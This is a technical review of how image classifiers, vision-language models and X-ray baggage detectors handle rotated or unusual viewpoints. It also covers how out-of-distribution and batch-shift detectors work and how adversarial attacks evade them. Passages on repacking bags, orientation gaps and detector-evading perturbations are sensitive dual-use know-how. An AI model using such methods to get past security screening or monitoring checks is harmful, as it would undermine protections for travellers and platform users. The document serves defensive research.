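*A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas et al., 2024) tested 24 people and a range of models on the same 147 pictures of 51 objects, shown without a background. The viewer had to choose between two names, one of them correct, so guessing would score about 50%.

Each participant took the test twice. In the first round, half of them saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and half for 150, followed by flickering coloured squares that interrupted further processing of the image. In the second round, they could look for as long as they liked.

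| Viewer | Upright (% correct) | Rotated (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0 | 98.9 |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0 | 88.4 |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2 | 69.8 |
| Vision-only networks, average of five | 99.6 | 67.1 |
| SWAG, the best of the five | 100 | 70.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 97.7 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 84.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1 | 62.5 |

With no time limit, rotation had no measurable effect on people, who took two seconds on average to answer. The vision-only networks lost more than 30 points. Among general-purpose models, Gemini 1.5 Flash did about as well as people, but Claude 3 Opus scored only 45.8% on rotated objects. A score below 50% need not mean that the model chose the wrong name more often than the right one, because the researchers also counted any answer outside the two options as wrong.

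People who saw a picture for 40 milliseconds scored about the same as the networks but made different mistakes. Different networks tended to fail on the same pictures. For example, they labelled a stretcher as a matchstick, perhaps because its legs look like matchsticks, while most people recognised the stretcher from its overall shape. People had more trouble with a jellyfish, which in a brief flash could look like a lampshade. A person who has time to look is therefore a useful backup for a classifier, since the two fail on somewhat different objects.

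Ollikka and colleagues chose their pictures in a way that biases the test against the networks. They rendered each object in 180 random orientations, ran the EfficientNet-L2 network from Abbas and Deny's study on all of them, and picked one pose that it recognised and one that it did not. It never failed on six of the objects, which left 51 recognised poses and 45 unrecognised ones. For the second option, they used the wrong answer that the network rated most likely. Networks share many of their errors, so pictures that fool one are likely to fool the others, and a test made from such pictures will understate how well networks do in general.

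The researchers left EfficientNet-L2 out of the comparison and reported the two groups of pictures separately. On the poses that EfficientNet-L2 had recognised, the other five networks averaged 80.0%, and SWAG scored 82%. On those that had fooled it, they averaged 54.2%, hardly better than guessing. People did equally well on both groups. The first group is biased in the networks' favour, since it contains only poses that a strong network could handle, yet people still did much better on it than the networks. The gap is therefore real, but the overall average of 67.1% exaggerates it. Ollikka and colleagues put EfficientNet-L2's failure rate on random poses at 14.5%. Weighting the two groups by that rate gives the five networks a score of roughly 76%.

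Some of the general-purpose models had the same bias. GPT-4o scored 18 points lower on the second group, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 32 points lower, and Gemini 1.5 Flash only 4.7 points lower.

The two options also made the task easier than a security classifier's. A person or a language model can look at a puzzling shape, read "stretcher" and "matchstick", and work out which fits better. The vision-only networks could not use the options this way, because they scored all 1,000 of their categories before the researchers compared the two. A content filter that has to identify what an uploaded picture shows without a shortlist has less information than Gemini had here. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that Gemini's score may come either from reconsidering the image with the options in mind or from different training data.

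### Training on the worst viewpoints

Alcorn and colleagues' retraining failed on new objects, but it used only one object per category. In 2023, Ruan, Dong and colleagues, in *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, tried again with 1,000 synthetic objects, ten in each of 100 categories. They trained on nine from each category and kept the tenth for testing. Their method extends robust training from flat images to viewpoints in three dimensions:

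1. Collect images of each object from many known camera positions and use them to train a neural radiance field. This is a small network that stores the colour and density at each point in space and can render the object from new positions.
2. For each object, place 15 bell-shaped clouds in the space of camera settings. Draw 100 settings from them, render the views and measure the classifier's loss on each. Move and reshape the clouds towards settings with a high loss, and repeat this 50 times.
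3. Draw views from the finished clouds. Half the time, take them from the clouds of another object in the same category, since a view that hides what makes one sofa recognisable usually does the same for another.
4. Train the classifier on these views mixed with ordinary photographs, at a ratio of 1 to 32.
5. The classifier has now changed, so its weak viewpoints may have moved. Update the clouds for one randomly chosen object per category, in ten rounds instead of 50, and return to step 3. Ruan and colleagues did this for 60 passes through the data.

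Updating only one object per category each time keeps the cost manageable. The objective is

$$\min_f\;\sum_i\;\max_{p_i}\;\Big[\mathbb{E}_{v\sim p_i}\,L\big(f(x_i(v)),y_i\big)+\lambda H(p_i)\Big],$$

where $p_i$ is the distribution of viewpoints for object $i$, $x_i(v)$ is its image from viewpoint $v$, and $H$ measures how spread out the distribution is. Without the last term, the clouds could shrink onto a single bad view, and the classifier would learn to handle only that one.

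The table gives accuracy on ordinary photographs and on views drawn from the clouds of test objects, in percent.

| Training | ResNet-50, photographs | ResNet-50, bad views | ViT-B/16, photographs | ViT-B/16, bad views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 85.6 | 9.0 | 92.9 | 29.1 |
| With random views | 85.8 | 33.5 | 92.8 | 67.3 |
| With the worst views | 85.7 | 59.6 | 92.6 | 83.1 |

Training on bad views improved accuracy on new objects far more than in Alcorn and colleagues' experiment, with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary photographs. Nine objects per category may have been enough for the network to learn something general about each category, although the tests differ too much to be sure. Training on random views produced about half of the improvement for ResNet-50 and about 70% of it for ViT-B/16. A simpler version, with one cloud per object instead of 15, did nearly as well for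 ResNet-50, at 58.8%.

The figures for bad views are averages over views drawn from the clouds, not worst cases. The original images also showed the objects from above, so it is unclear how the trained networks would do on views from underneath.

The 50-point gain in the table nearly disappears in tests with real objects. ResNet-50's accuracy on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs that includes unusual viewpoints, rose from 35.9% to 37.4%. On videos of real shoes, cameras, mugs, chairs and computers, it rose by between 0.5 and 5.5 points. The videos were not chosen to show the viewpoints the network handles worst, so the method had fewer errors to correct. Differences between synthetic and real objects may also have contributed to the weak results.

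Ruan and colleagues also tested 40 published networks on 100,000 bad views. The best scored 29.4%, while their trained ViT-B/16 scored 75.5%. That comparison probably overstates the benefit of their method, because the views appear to show the same 1,000 objects, and their network had trained on 900 of them.

### Vision-language models in 2026

Vision-language models are general-purpose models that take both pictures and text. They can recognise a rotated object, and they can also reason about its orientation, for example by working out how it would look from another side. A security classifier needs recognition, but most of the tests from 2026 measure reasoning, so a poor score on them doesn't mean that the model would miss a weapon.

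Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Yet Unpredictable*, tested whether models that can read upside-down text can also predict what text will say when turned upside down. They used nine fairly small open models and 342 pictures of short strings whose characters turn into other readable characters when rotated 180 degrees, as "86" becomes "98". Six of the models read more than 93% of the strings correctly, both before and after rotation. When the models saw only the first picture and had to predict what it would say upside down, the best one was right 6.14% of the time. Several models failed in much the same way when they received the string as plain text, so poor vision can't be the whole cause.

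The high reading scores are weak evidence of robustness to rotation, because a turned string in this test still looks like ordinary upright text. A second set tests this robustness more directly, with 68 pictures that each show one thing upright and another upside down. The nine models identified 56% to 75% of the upright versions and 41% to 59% of the turned ones. Some of that gap may come from the subject rather than the angle, since the two versions depict different things. The models predicted the turned version from the upright one in at most 26% of cases.

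Spatial reasoning is also difficult for larger models. *MultiView-Bench* (Zhang, Sui and colleagues, 2026) showed 15 models from the Claude, Gemini and GPT families six views of a scene with three marked axes and asked where one object lay relative to another. On the hardest version, scores ranged from 2.0% for GPT-4o to 63.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while guessing would score 3.7%. The models could usually name the objects and describe their positions within a single picture, but they went wrong when they had to work out which way the axes pointed in three dimensions.

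There is less evidence on recognition itself. The 97.7% for Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model, is from a test in which it chose between two names for objects shown without a background. The earlier test of OWLv2 on people suggests that broad training doesn't remove the problem for detectors. Mithila (2026) reports in *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* that Gemma-3 mistook a rotated photograph of an elderly man for an animal, but tested only a handful of images.

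In Zhang and colleagues' tests, no model scored above 34% with a single view, but giving the eight newest models six views raised their scores by 25.5 points on average. A defender could add a second camera, which might help such a model recognise an object that points straight at the first. But the benchmark measured how well models locate objects, so someone would have to test this directly.

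## Tests on X-ray security images

Some baggage scanners take two or more pictures of each bag from different directions, so they offer a direct test of whether an extra view makes up for a bad one. The need is also greater than in photography. A camera records light from an object's surface, while an X-ray scanner measures how much radiation gets through the bag. Along each line from the source to the sensor, the intensity that arrives is

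$$I=I_0\exp\Big(-\int\mu(s)\,ds\Big),$$

where $I_0$ is the intensity that left the source and $\mu(s)$ is how strongly the material at point $s$ absorbs or scatters X-rays. The integral adds up everything on the line, so the picture doesn't record how deep an object is or which of two objects lies on top. What remains is mostly a silhouette, and from some directions the silhouette loses the shape that identifies the object. In a photograph taken from an odd angle, surface texture may still give the object away, but X-ray images have little texture. Items on the same line also overlap in the picture, although the front one doesn't hide the other completely, as it would in a photograph.

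Objects in a bag have no usual orientation. Tilting an object toward or away from the X-ray source changes the shape of its silhouette, and randomly rotating flat training images can't reproduce that change.

### How detectors learn and how researchers score them

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) found 4,239 firearms in carry-on bags at US checkpoints in 2018, about one for every 200,000 passengers. Researchers who need thousands of images of weapons therefore usually pack the bags themselves. Liang, Sigman and colleagues (2019) did this with TSA funding for *Toward Automatic Threat Recognition for Airport X-ray Baggage Screening*. They filled bags with clothes, electronics and other ordinary things, added a prohibited item to each, and varied its position and orientation. They spent over 400 hours producing 13,786 labelled images showing 62 firearms, 40 sharp items, 10 blunt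 weapons and 70 containers of liquid.

Annotators drew a box around each item and recorded its category. The detectors were pretrained on ordinary photographs, then trained on 70% of the X-ray images and tested on 20%. The ten blunt weapons appear in 3,366 images, so nearly every test image of one must show a weapon that was also in the training images. Alcorn and colleagues' retrained network mostly failed on unfamiliar objects, so the X-ray scores may overstate how well the detectors would do on a weapon missing from their training images.

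A detector outputs boxes, each with a category and a confidence score. A box counts as correct if the category is right and the box matches the annotator's closely enough, which usually means that the area the two share is at least half of the total area they cover. At any given confidence threshold,

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{correct boxes}}{\text{all boxes}},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{\text{items found}}{\text{all items}}.$$

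Lowering the threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision. Average precision is the area under the precision-recall curve, so a perfect detector scores 1.

This score is an awkward measure of security. Recall is one minus the miss rate, except that a badly fitting box counts as a miss even if it would have made a guard open the bag. Average precision also combines results across all thresholds, so it doesn't show the miss rate at the threshold a checkpoint would use. And precision depends on how common prohibited items are. Every image in this dataset contained one, while almost no real bag does, so precision at a checkpoint would be far lower.

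### One view against several

The scanner in the 2019 study takes two pictures of each bag from nearly perpendicular directions. Liang and colleagues scored the same detector in two ways. They first scored each picture separately, then counted an item as found in both pictures if the detector found it in either.

| Category | Average precision, one view | Average precision, two views |
|---|---|---|
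| Sharp items | 0.786 | 0.935 |
| Blunt weapons | 0.980 | 0.995 |
| Firearms | 0.947 | 0.984 |
| Liquids | 0.976 | 0.994 |

In every category, the second view closed at least 70% of the gap to a perfect score, though the counting rule somewhat inflates this gain. Suppose the detector finds a knife in one picture, misses it in the other, and raises one false alarm. When the pictures are scored separately, one of its two boxes is correct, so its precision is 50%. The two-view rule counts the single find twice, which raises precision to 67% even though the boxes are the same.

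An earlier TSA-funded project avoids this problem by counting bags. In *Automatic threat recognition of prohibited items at aviation checkpoints with x-ray imaging*, Liang, Heilmann and colleagues used a different scanner with four views. They staged the bags with weapons but measured false alarms on 15,000 scans of real airport traffic. At a 1% false-alarm rate, their detector found firearms in 91.9% of single views and in 95.5% of bags when detection in any of the four views counted. At a 3% false-alarm rate, it found sharp items in 89.8% of single views and 94.0% of bags.

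So three extra views cut the misses by a little under half, which is much less than one might expect. For two views $A$ and $B$,

$$\Pr[\text{both miss}]=\Pr[A\text{ misses}]\cdot\Pr[B\text{ misses}\mid A\text{ misses}].$$

If failures in different views were independent, a detector that misses 8.1% of firearms in one view would miss only $0.081^4$ in all four, or about one bag in 23,000. It actually missed about one in 22. Part of the difference comes from the threshold. Four views give four chances of a false alarm, so the detector has to be stricter with each view to keep the total false-alarm rate at 1%. But if failures were independent, the miss rate in each view would have to rise to 46% to produce the overall miss rate of 4.5%. It is much more likely that the detector often failed on the same bags in different views.

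In *Dual-view X-ray Detection*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested a second view on far more data. Their dataset, LDXray, has 146,997 pairs of X-ray images of passengers' bags at transport hubs. Its 12 categories include no weapons, only everyday items such as phones, laptops, umbrellas and drinks. Their system runs an ordinary detector on the main view and a second detector on the other view, to search for categories that the first detects poorly. Because the scanner's geometry is fixed, an item's position along one axis of the second image shows where to look in the main one. A specialist model then re-examines that part of the main image.

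With seven different detectors, this raised average precision over all categories by only 0.3 to 2.4 points out of 100. Eight of the categories couldn't change, because the system left them to the main view. Most of the gain came from umbrellas, which improved by between 3 and 25 points depending on the detector. Umbrellas are rare in the data, with 879 examples among 353,646 labelled items, but a similarly rare category of liquid, with 873 examples, never gained more than 2.5 points. Tao and colleagues don't report how the specialist models do with the main view alone, so the second view may account for only part of the gain.

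A system can also combine the views before it makes a decision. *Multi-view X-ray R-CNN* (Steitz, Saeedan and Roth, 2018) uses the known positions of the sources and sensors to merge the features from all the views in three dimensions. Weak evidence from several views can then add up to an alarm, even when no single view would be enough to trigger one.

Cases where the detector misses an item in every view matter more when an attacker packs the bag. The staged tests show how often this happened with arrangements that staff happened to try, but an attacker needs only one arrangement that works, however rare. Perpendicular views make such an arrangement harder to find, because an object turned to hide its shape from one beam usually shows more of it to the other. They help much less with an unfamiliar kind of item, because the same detector, with the same gaps in its training, examines both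 images.

### What the datasets contain

Most other published results use single views from a few public datasets. In *Seeing Through the Data*, Isaac-Medina, Yucer and colleagues analysed three of the most common. OPIXray has 8,885 images of five kinds of blade. SIXray has over a million images from subway stations, but only 8,929 contain a prohibited item. PIDray covers 12 categories, from guns and knives to lighters and power banks, and some of its test images show deliberately hidden items.

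The researchers measured each item's size, position and proportions in the picture. The training and test images matched closely on all three, apart from small differences in size, so scores on these test sets estimate the miss rate under $P$, not under $Q$. The researchers also found that the items six detectors missed tended to be smaller in the picture than items in the test set as a whole.

They did not make the same comparison for orientation. The labels in these datasets record each item's type and location, but not its orientation. An item's proportions in the picture are a poor substitute, because they depend on its design as well as its pose. *Illicit object detection in X-ray imaging using deep learning techniques* (Cani, Diou and colleagues, July 2025) compares ten detectors on six datasets. It lists orientation among the factors that affect an object's appearance, but doesn't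 report results by orientation. Neither do the two TSA-funded studies or Tao and colleagues.

A team that packs its own test bags could record the angle of each item and report a miss rate for each range of angles, if it had enough images of the rare angles. Public papers don't include this breakdown, but screening agencies may have made one and kept it private, since publishing it would show smugglers which angles are missed most often.

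PIDray's hidden items come closest to an attack. In Cani and colleagues' comparison, average precision was 11 to 20 points lower on images with hidden items than on the easy images, which each contain a single item. For the six detectors that Isaac-Medina and colleagues tested, it was 14 to 27 points lower. Overlap in OPIXray made less difference, with none of the ten detectors losing more than 5 points between the images with little or no overlap and those with the most. Two add-ons designed for overlapping items in X-ray images each lowered the average score of YOLOv8, a widely used general detector, from 0.80 to about 0.73 over the six datasets, perhaps because they were built for older detectors.

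Cani and colleagues also trained detectors on images from one scanner and tested them on images from another. Average precision ranged from 0.42 to 0.65. They give no scores for training and testing on the same scanner, so it isn't clear how much the change of scanner contributed to these low scores.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from bags that researchers or inspectors staged, or that ordinary travellers carried. Liang and colleagues hid some of their weapons to imitate smugglers, and PIDray also includes deliberately hidden items, but nobody in these tests saw the detector's output and then repacked the bag. An attacker who could do that might cause a much higher miss rate. Cani and colleagues list one dataset, X-Adv, with test images that researchers designed to fool detectors, but they left it out of their comparison.

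### Human screeners and viewpoint

Since the early 2000s, psychologists have studied how viewpoint affects people's performance in airport screening. In *How Image Based Factors and Human Factors Contribute to Threat Detection Performance*, Bolfing, Halbherr and Schwaninger compared the importance of how difficult an item's view is, how much other objects overlap it, and how complex and large the bag is. They also examined the screener's age and training. In tests, applicants for screening jobs recognised prohibited items less well in unusual views than in familiar ones. Training improves detection considerably and seems to weaken the effect of some image factors.

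Ollikka and colleagues found that people recognise rotated objects almost perfectly when they have time, but their pictures showed one object's surface with no background. A screener sees overlapping silhouettes and has to decide quickly, which may explain the different result.

The tests for human screeners vary viewpoint, overlap and complexity separately, so they can show how much each one matters. Using the same design in the detector studies above would have shown whether people and detectors have trouble with the same views. If they do, human review, like a second view, adds less protection than the two miss rates suggest, because the misses tend to coincide.

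Screeners currently look at every bag, and a detector would highlight suspicious items on their screens. The four-view study by Liang and colleagues describes a longer-term TSA aim of having screeners look only at bags that set off an alarm. They could then dismiss false alarms, but would never see a weapon the detector had missed.

### Computed tomography and synthetic images

Computed tomography (CT) measures a bag from many directions and reconstructs a three-dimensional image of its contents. A person or program can then separate items that would overlap in a flat image and view each from any side. Cani and colleagues note that CT takes significantly longer and needs substantially more expensive equipment, so most scanners still produce flat images from a single view. None of the X-ray studies above tested a detector on CT scans. A CT detector would still have to learn from examples,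 but its designers could rotate a scanned weapon to any orientation in software, or use a network designed to handle three-dimensional rotation.

For flat scanners, designers can generate the missing poses. This is simpler than for photographs because, under the intensity formula, the fractions of radiation that two overlapping items let through are multiplied together. If a weapon alone lets through 40% at some point in the picture and the bag lets through 50%, together they let through about 20%. A program can therefore compute a weapon's silhouette from any angle and multiply it into a scan of a harmless bag. The result is approximate because real beams contain a range of energies and some of the radiation scatters.

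Synthetic poses may also help less on real scans than on synthetic ones, as Ruan and colleagues found with photographs. A team that trains on synthetic X-rays should therefore test the detector on real scans of weapons and orientations that were not in the training images.

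## Experiments on detecting inputs unlike the training data

A team that can't collect or generate every missing pose can instead try to detect inputs unlike anything in the training data and send them to another check. Researchers have developed two kinds of test for this. An out-of-distribution detector examines one input at a time and flags any that seem unfamiliar. A batch test compares a collection of recent inputs with older ones and raises an alarm if the mixture has changed, but doesn't identify the inputs responsible. Out-of-distribution detectors suit a security checkpoint, while batch tests are more useful to platform operators who want to know whether their classifier still fits their traffic.

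### Flagging one odd input

The simplest detector reuses the classifier's own confidence:

1. Run the input $x$ through the classifier, which gives each class $k$ a raw score $z_k$.
2. Turn the raw scores into probabilities, $p_k=e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$.
3. Take the largest probability as the familiarity score $s(x)$.
4. Flag the input if $s(x)$ is below a threshold $\tau$. Engineers choose $\tau$ using ordinary inputs held back from training, often so that 95% of them pass.

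With three classes, raw scores of 5, 1 and 0 give a familiarity of 0.98, while 2, 1.5 and 1 give 0.51. A threshold of 0.8 would pass the first input and flag the second.

Other detectors replace step 3. The energy score uses $\log\sum_k e^{z_k}$, which keeps the overall size of the raw scores, information that the probabilities discard. Nearest-neighbour detectors flag an input if its internal features, the numbers the network computes just before the raw scores, are far from those of every training example.

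Researchers usually compare detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random unfamiliar input as less familiar than a random ordinary one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, and a perfect detector gets 100%. *TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) tested 15 published detectors on four networks trained on ImageNet, using pictures that didn't belong to any ImageNet category. The best detector averaged 87%. On ResNet-50, the confidence score described above had an AUROC of 81%, and a threshold that flagged 95% of the unfamiliar pictures also flagged 59% of the ordinary ones.

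The unfamiliar pictures in such tests show new kinds of objects, but a smuggler may present a familiar object at an unfamiliar angle. A confidence threshold of 0.8 would still accept the poses that Inception-v3 mislabelled with high confidence in Alcorn and colleagues' tests.

### Noticing that a batch has changed

A standard batch test uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures how far apart two sets of inputs are:

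1. Take $m$ ordinary inputs $x_i$ and $n$ recent inputs $x'_i$, and reduce each to a short list of features.
2. Define the similarity of two inputs as $\kappa(a,b)=e^{-\lVert a-b\rVert^2/\sigma}$, which is 1 for identical features and close to 0 for very different ones. The scale $\sigma$ is the median distance between inputs.
3. Add the average similarity within each set and subtract twice the average similarity between the sets:

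$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}\kappa(x_i,x_j)+\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}\kappa(x'_i,x'_j)-\frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j}\kappa(x_i,x'_j).$$

4. Shuffle all the inputs together, split them at random into two sets of the original sizes, and repeat the calculation many times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a value as large as the real one, raise an alarm.

If both sets come from the same distribution, inputs are as similar to those in the other set as to those in their own, and the result is close to zero.

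Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, measured how large a batch such tests need. They altered the MNIST and CIFAR-10 datasets by adding noise; rotating, shifting and enlarging images; removing examples of one class; or applying a simple pixel attack on the classifier. The best method overall, which was simpler than MMD, tested each of the classifier's output probabilities separately and raised an alarm if any one had changed enough, after a correction for the number of tests. The table shows how often it detected the change, in percent.

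| Change | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0 | 14 | 40 | 54 |
| Medium | 14 | 38 | 66 | 76 |
| Large | 32 | 82 | 96 | 100 |
| Any size, 10% of images altered | 11 | 25 | 54 | 66 |
| Any size, 50% altered | 14 | 53 | 72 | 85 |
| Any size, 100% altered | 26 | 64 | 84 | 86 |

MMD did somewhat worse, detecting large changes 68% of the time with 100 images and 93% with 1,000. The best method detected the mildest mixture of rotation, shifting and enlargement, which used 10-degree rotations, 30% of the time with 100 images and 70% with 1,000. When the mixture used 90-degree rotations and larger shifts and enlargements, it detected the change 70% of the time with 100 images and 97% with 1,000.

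The row for 10% is the most relevant to security, though most attackers need a far smaller share. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that single-input detectors may be better when few inputs are affected. Batch tests, like the theoretical guarantees for batches, protect poorly against a lone smuggler.

An alarm doesn't necessarily mean the classifier is making more mistakes. In one experiment, the researchers trained a classifier on photographs of 100 objects taken from one half of a turntable's rotation and tested it on photographs from the other half. The batch test detected the change, but the classifier's accuracy did not drop. The test also found a harmless difference between the official training and test sets of MNIST, apparently because the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right.

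To find out whether a change in the inputs matters, Rabanser and colleagues train a second model to tell old inputs from new ones. A person then labels the inputs that this model most confidently classifies as new, and the team checks the original classifier's answers on them. This takes far fewer labels than checking the whole batch. However, the researchers say their approach does not defend against worst-case attacks. When images are reduced to a few features, the test cannot distinguish many different images, and an attacker can look for harmful ones among them.

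### Altering an unfamiliar input until it passes

In *Better the Devil you Know*, Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019) tested detectors that judge one input at a time. The attacker starts with a picture unlike the training data and perturbs its pixels to make the classifier confident in a chosen label. The same perturbation helps the picture get past the detectors, because they flag inputs that the classifier labels with low confidence.

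They tried this on two detectors for networks trained on CIFAR-10. ODIN rescales the classifier's scores and slightly adjusts the image before measuring confidence. The other method trains the classifier to give low-confidence predictions on artificial images near the edge of the training data. Each detector's threshold lets 95% of ordinary images pass. The table gives the percentage of altered unfamiliar images that also passed, for changes of up to 8 or 16 levels per pixel on a scale of 0 to 255.

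| Source of the images | ODIN, 8 levels | ODIN, 16 levels | Trained to be unsure, 8 levels | Trained to be unsure, 16 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.8 | 97.4 | 46.4 | 47.5 |
| Internet photographs | 81.6 | 98.7 | 42.5 | 45.4 |
| MNIST digits | 72.6 | 99.8 | 4.6 | 5.2 |
| Random noise | 0 | 4.2 | 20.9 | 21.9 |

ODIN caught more than 78% of the unaltered images from every source. Its success on altered noise depended on the network, and nearly all of that noise passed when the researchers used a different one. The second detector resisted the attack better, but Sehwag and colleagues suspect that this was because its gradients gave the attack little useful direction. A search that doesn't rely on gradients might evade it more often.

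Training the network to resist pixel perturbations of familiar images gave only partial protection. It reduced the attack's success on CIFAR-10 images from 100% to 22.9%, but altered ImageNet pictures still received the chosen label 44.9% of the time and altered noise 87.9%. The researchers then added a "background" class and trained the network to assign 5,000 unfamiliar images to it, even after an attack had altered them. The success rate for ImageNet pictures fell to 7.4% when the class contained ImageNet pictures and to 15.8% when it contained pictures from another collection, VOC12, so some of the protection carried over to a new source. Accuracy on ordinary images dropped by at most 1 percentage point. An attacker can still choose a source that the defender never thought of.

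Later work supports training on attacked outliers. *HALO* (2025) uses a small two-dimensional example to argue that robust training on familiar inputs doesn't make outlier detection robust unless the model also trains on attacked outliers. In *RODEO* (2025), an outlier detector with ordinary training scored 93.1 on CIFAR-10 but 0.0 under a 1,000-step pixel attack. Robust training lowered the score without an attack to 87.4 but raised the score under attack to 70.2. On MVTec-AD, a set of photographs of manufactured products, even the robustly trained detector fell from 61.5 to 14.9 under attack.

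Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, tried to protect existing detectors without retraining the classifier. Their method, ROSS, adds random noise to 25 copies of the input and takes the median familiarity score. It raises that score if the copies' scores broadly agree, because scores for unfamiliar inputs tend to vary more. On CIFAR-10, an attack that changed each pixel by up to 2 levels reduced the ordinary confidence score's AUROC to 58%. Changes of up to 8 levels reduced it to 4%, meaning that an altered unfamiliar image scored as more familiar than an ordinary one 96% of the time.

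The best version of ROSS kept an AUROC of 81% at 2 levels and 59% at 8. On CIFAR-100, its AUROC fell to 45% at 8 levels, worse than guessing. These attacks followed the gradient of the underlying score, not of the complete ROSS calculation, so an attacker who targets the whole detector may do better.

Gursoy and Mansard's detector combines three warning signs: a low energy score, a prediction that a small change could overturn, and predictions that differ when the image is flipped or cropped. They tested it with ten pixel attacks designed to fool only the classifier. It had a higher average AUROC than the 15 published detectors on all four networks, but its scores were only 62% to 72%. To catch 95% of the attacked images, it would have to flag 71% to 89% of ordinary ones. Three of the published detectors that did well on unfamiliar pictures lost 26 to 28 points of AUROC on these attacks.

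Gursoy and Mansard acknowledge that their detector is not robust to an attacker who targets it directly. Images altered to get past it often also got past several other detectors that the attack had not targeted. An attacker might therefore succeed without knowing which detector the defender uses.

### Making a whole batch look ordinary

In *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors*, Kaya, Zafar and colleagues (2022) extended this kind of attack to batch tests. Their statistical indistinguishability attack alters many images together so that the classifier gives each one a chosen wrong label, while the classifier's internal features for the batch keep the same distribution as those for natural images. When the attack matched the features at only one layer, tests on other layers still detected it, so the final version matches them at every layer.

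The main test used SAMMD, a version of the MMD test designed to detect pixel attacks. SAMMD needed 30 to 50 images to detect three standard attacks every time. A ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 gave the chosen label to 97% of the new attack's images, but SAMMD detected batches of 300 only 6% of the time, about its false alarm rate. With batches of 1,000 images and another 1,000 to tune the test, its detection rate rose to 78%.

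The researchers also tried the attack on seven other published detectors:

- Four were single-input detectors of adversarial images. To catch 95% of the images from a standard attack, they had to flag between 34% and 83% of natural ones. Under the new attack, this rose to between 88% and 95%, where 95% is no better than guessing. The weakest of the four had little left to lose.
- Two looked for changes in a batch, one from Boeing 737s to Boeing 747s and the other from clear pictures to snowy ones. Both detected the change every time with 100 images. After the attack, neither detected it even with 300.
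- One was an out-of-distribution detector. The share of ordinary images it had to flag to catch 95% of unfamiliar ones rose from 19% to 95%.

In these tests the attacker had full access to the network. When Kaya and colleagues computed the images on one network and used them against another, only 24% to 46% fooled the classifier, and the best batch test detected at least 84% of the batches of 100. So keeping the model secret helps against this attack, at least if the attacker can't query it. But these batches contained only attack images, and an attacker who mixes a few into legitimate traffic would be much harder to detect.

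All these attacks change individual pixels, which a smuggler can't easily do to a scanner's image. Physical objects can sometimes have a similar effect. Sehwag and colleagues printed custom signs designed to be classified as real traffic signs, and the classifier gave them the intended label 95.2% of the time across a range of conditions.

### Why detection may be nearly as hard as classification

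It seems easier to notice that someone has tampered with an image than to recover its correct label. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, shows that the advantage is limited. Suppose a detector either labels an image or rejects it. Call it robust on an image $x$ up to distance $\epsilon$ if it labels $x$ correctly and labels or rejects every image within $\epsilon$ of $x$ without ever giving a wrong label. Tramèr turns this detector into a classifier that always answers and is robust up to distance $\epsilon/2$:

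1. The attacker moves $x$ by at most $\epsilon/2$ and submits the result, $\hat x$.
2. If the detector labels $\hat x$, return that label. It must be correct, because $\hat x$ is within $\epsilon$ of $x$.
3. If the detector rejects $\hat x$, search all the images within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for one that it accepts. At least one exists, because $x$ itself is that close.
4. Return the label of the accepted image. It is at most $\epsilon/2$ from $\hat x$, and therefore at most $\epsilon$ from $x$, so its label must be correct too.

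The search in step 3 is usually far too slow to run. Still, Tramèr argues that the result makes many published claims hard to believe. One paper reported that its CIFAR-10 detector had 75% accuracy against perturbations of size 2.9. By the theorem, this implies a slow classifier with 75% accuracy at size 1.45, but the best known classifier had 30% accuracy at that size. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any known.

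The implied breakthroughs could in principle be real, if slow computation makes robust classification much easier. Tramèr doubts this because the evidence suggests that robust classifiers lack data, not computing time. More likely, most designers tested their detectors only against fixed attacks that ignored the detector. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner had already bypassed ten proposed detectors. Results for detectors with mathematical proofs of robustness fit the theorem well. One provably kept 37% accuracy at a distance of 8 levels per pixel, and the best provable classifier kept 39% at half that distance.

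The theorem applies to any distance that satisfies the triangle inequality, as angles of rotation do, apart from the slight blending of pixels. A detector that is robust to rotations of 30 degrees either way would therefore give a classifier that is robust to 15. The search is easy for rotations because the program only has to turn the picture until the detector accepts it. But the theorem assumes that the attacker starts with an input from $P$ and can move it only a limited distance, so it doesn't show how hard it is to flag a strange object that wasn't made by altering an ordinary input.

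### False alarms when attacks are rare

When attacks are rare, most alarms can be false, as in the earlier baggage example. Suppose a platform receives one million inputs a day, of which 100 are attacks, and its detector catches 90% of the attacks and flags 1% of the other inputs.

| | Inputs | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Honest inputs | 999,900 | 9,999 | 989,901 |
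| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,089 | 989,911 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms are real, or about one in 112. If a person needs one minute per alarm, reviewing them all takes 168 hours a day, or 21 people working eight-hour shifts. Catching every attack would add only ten alarms, while halving the false-positive rate would nearly halve the total. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%.

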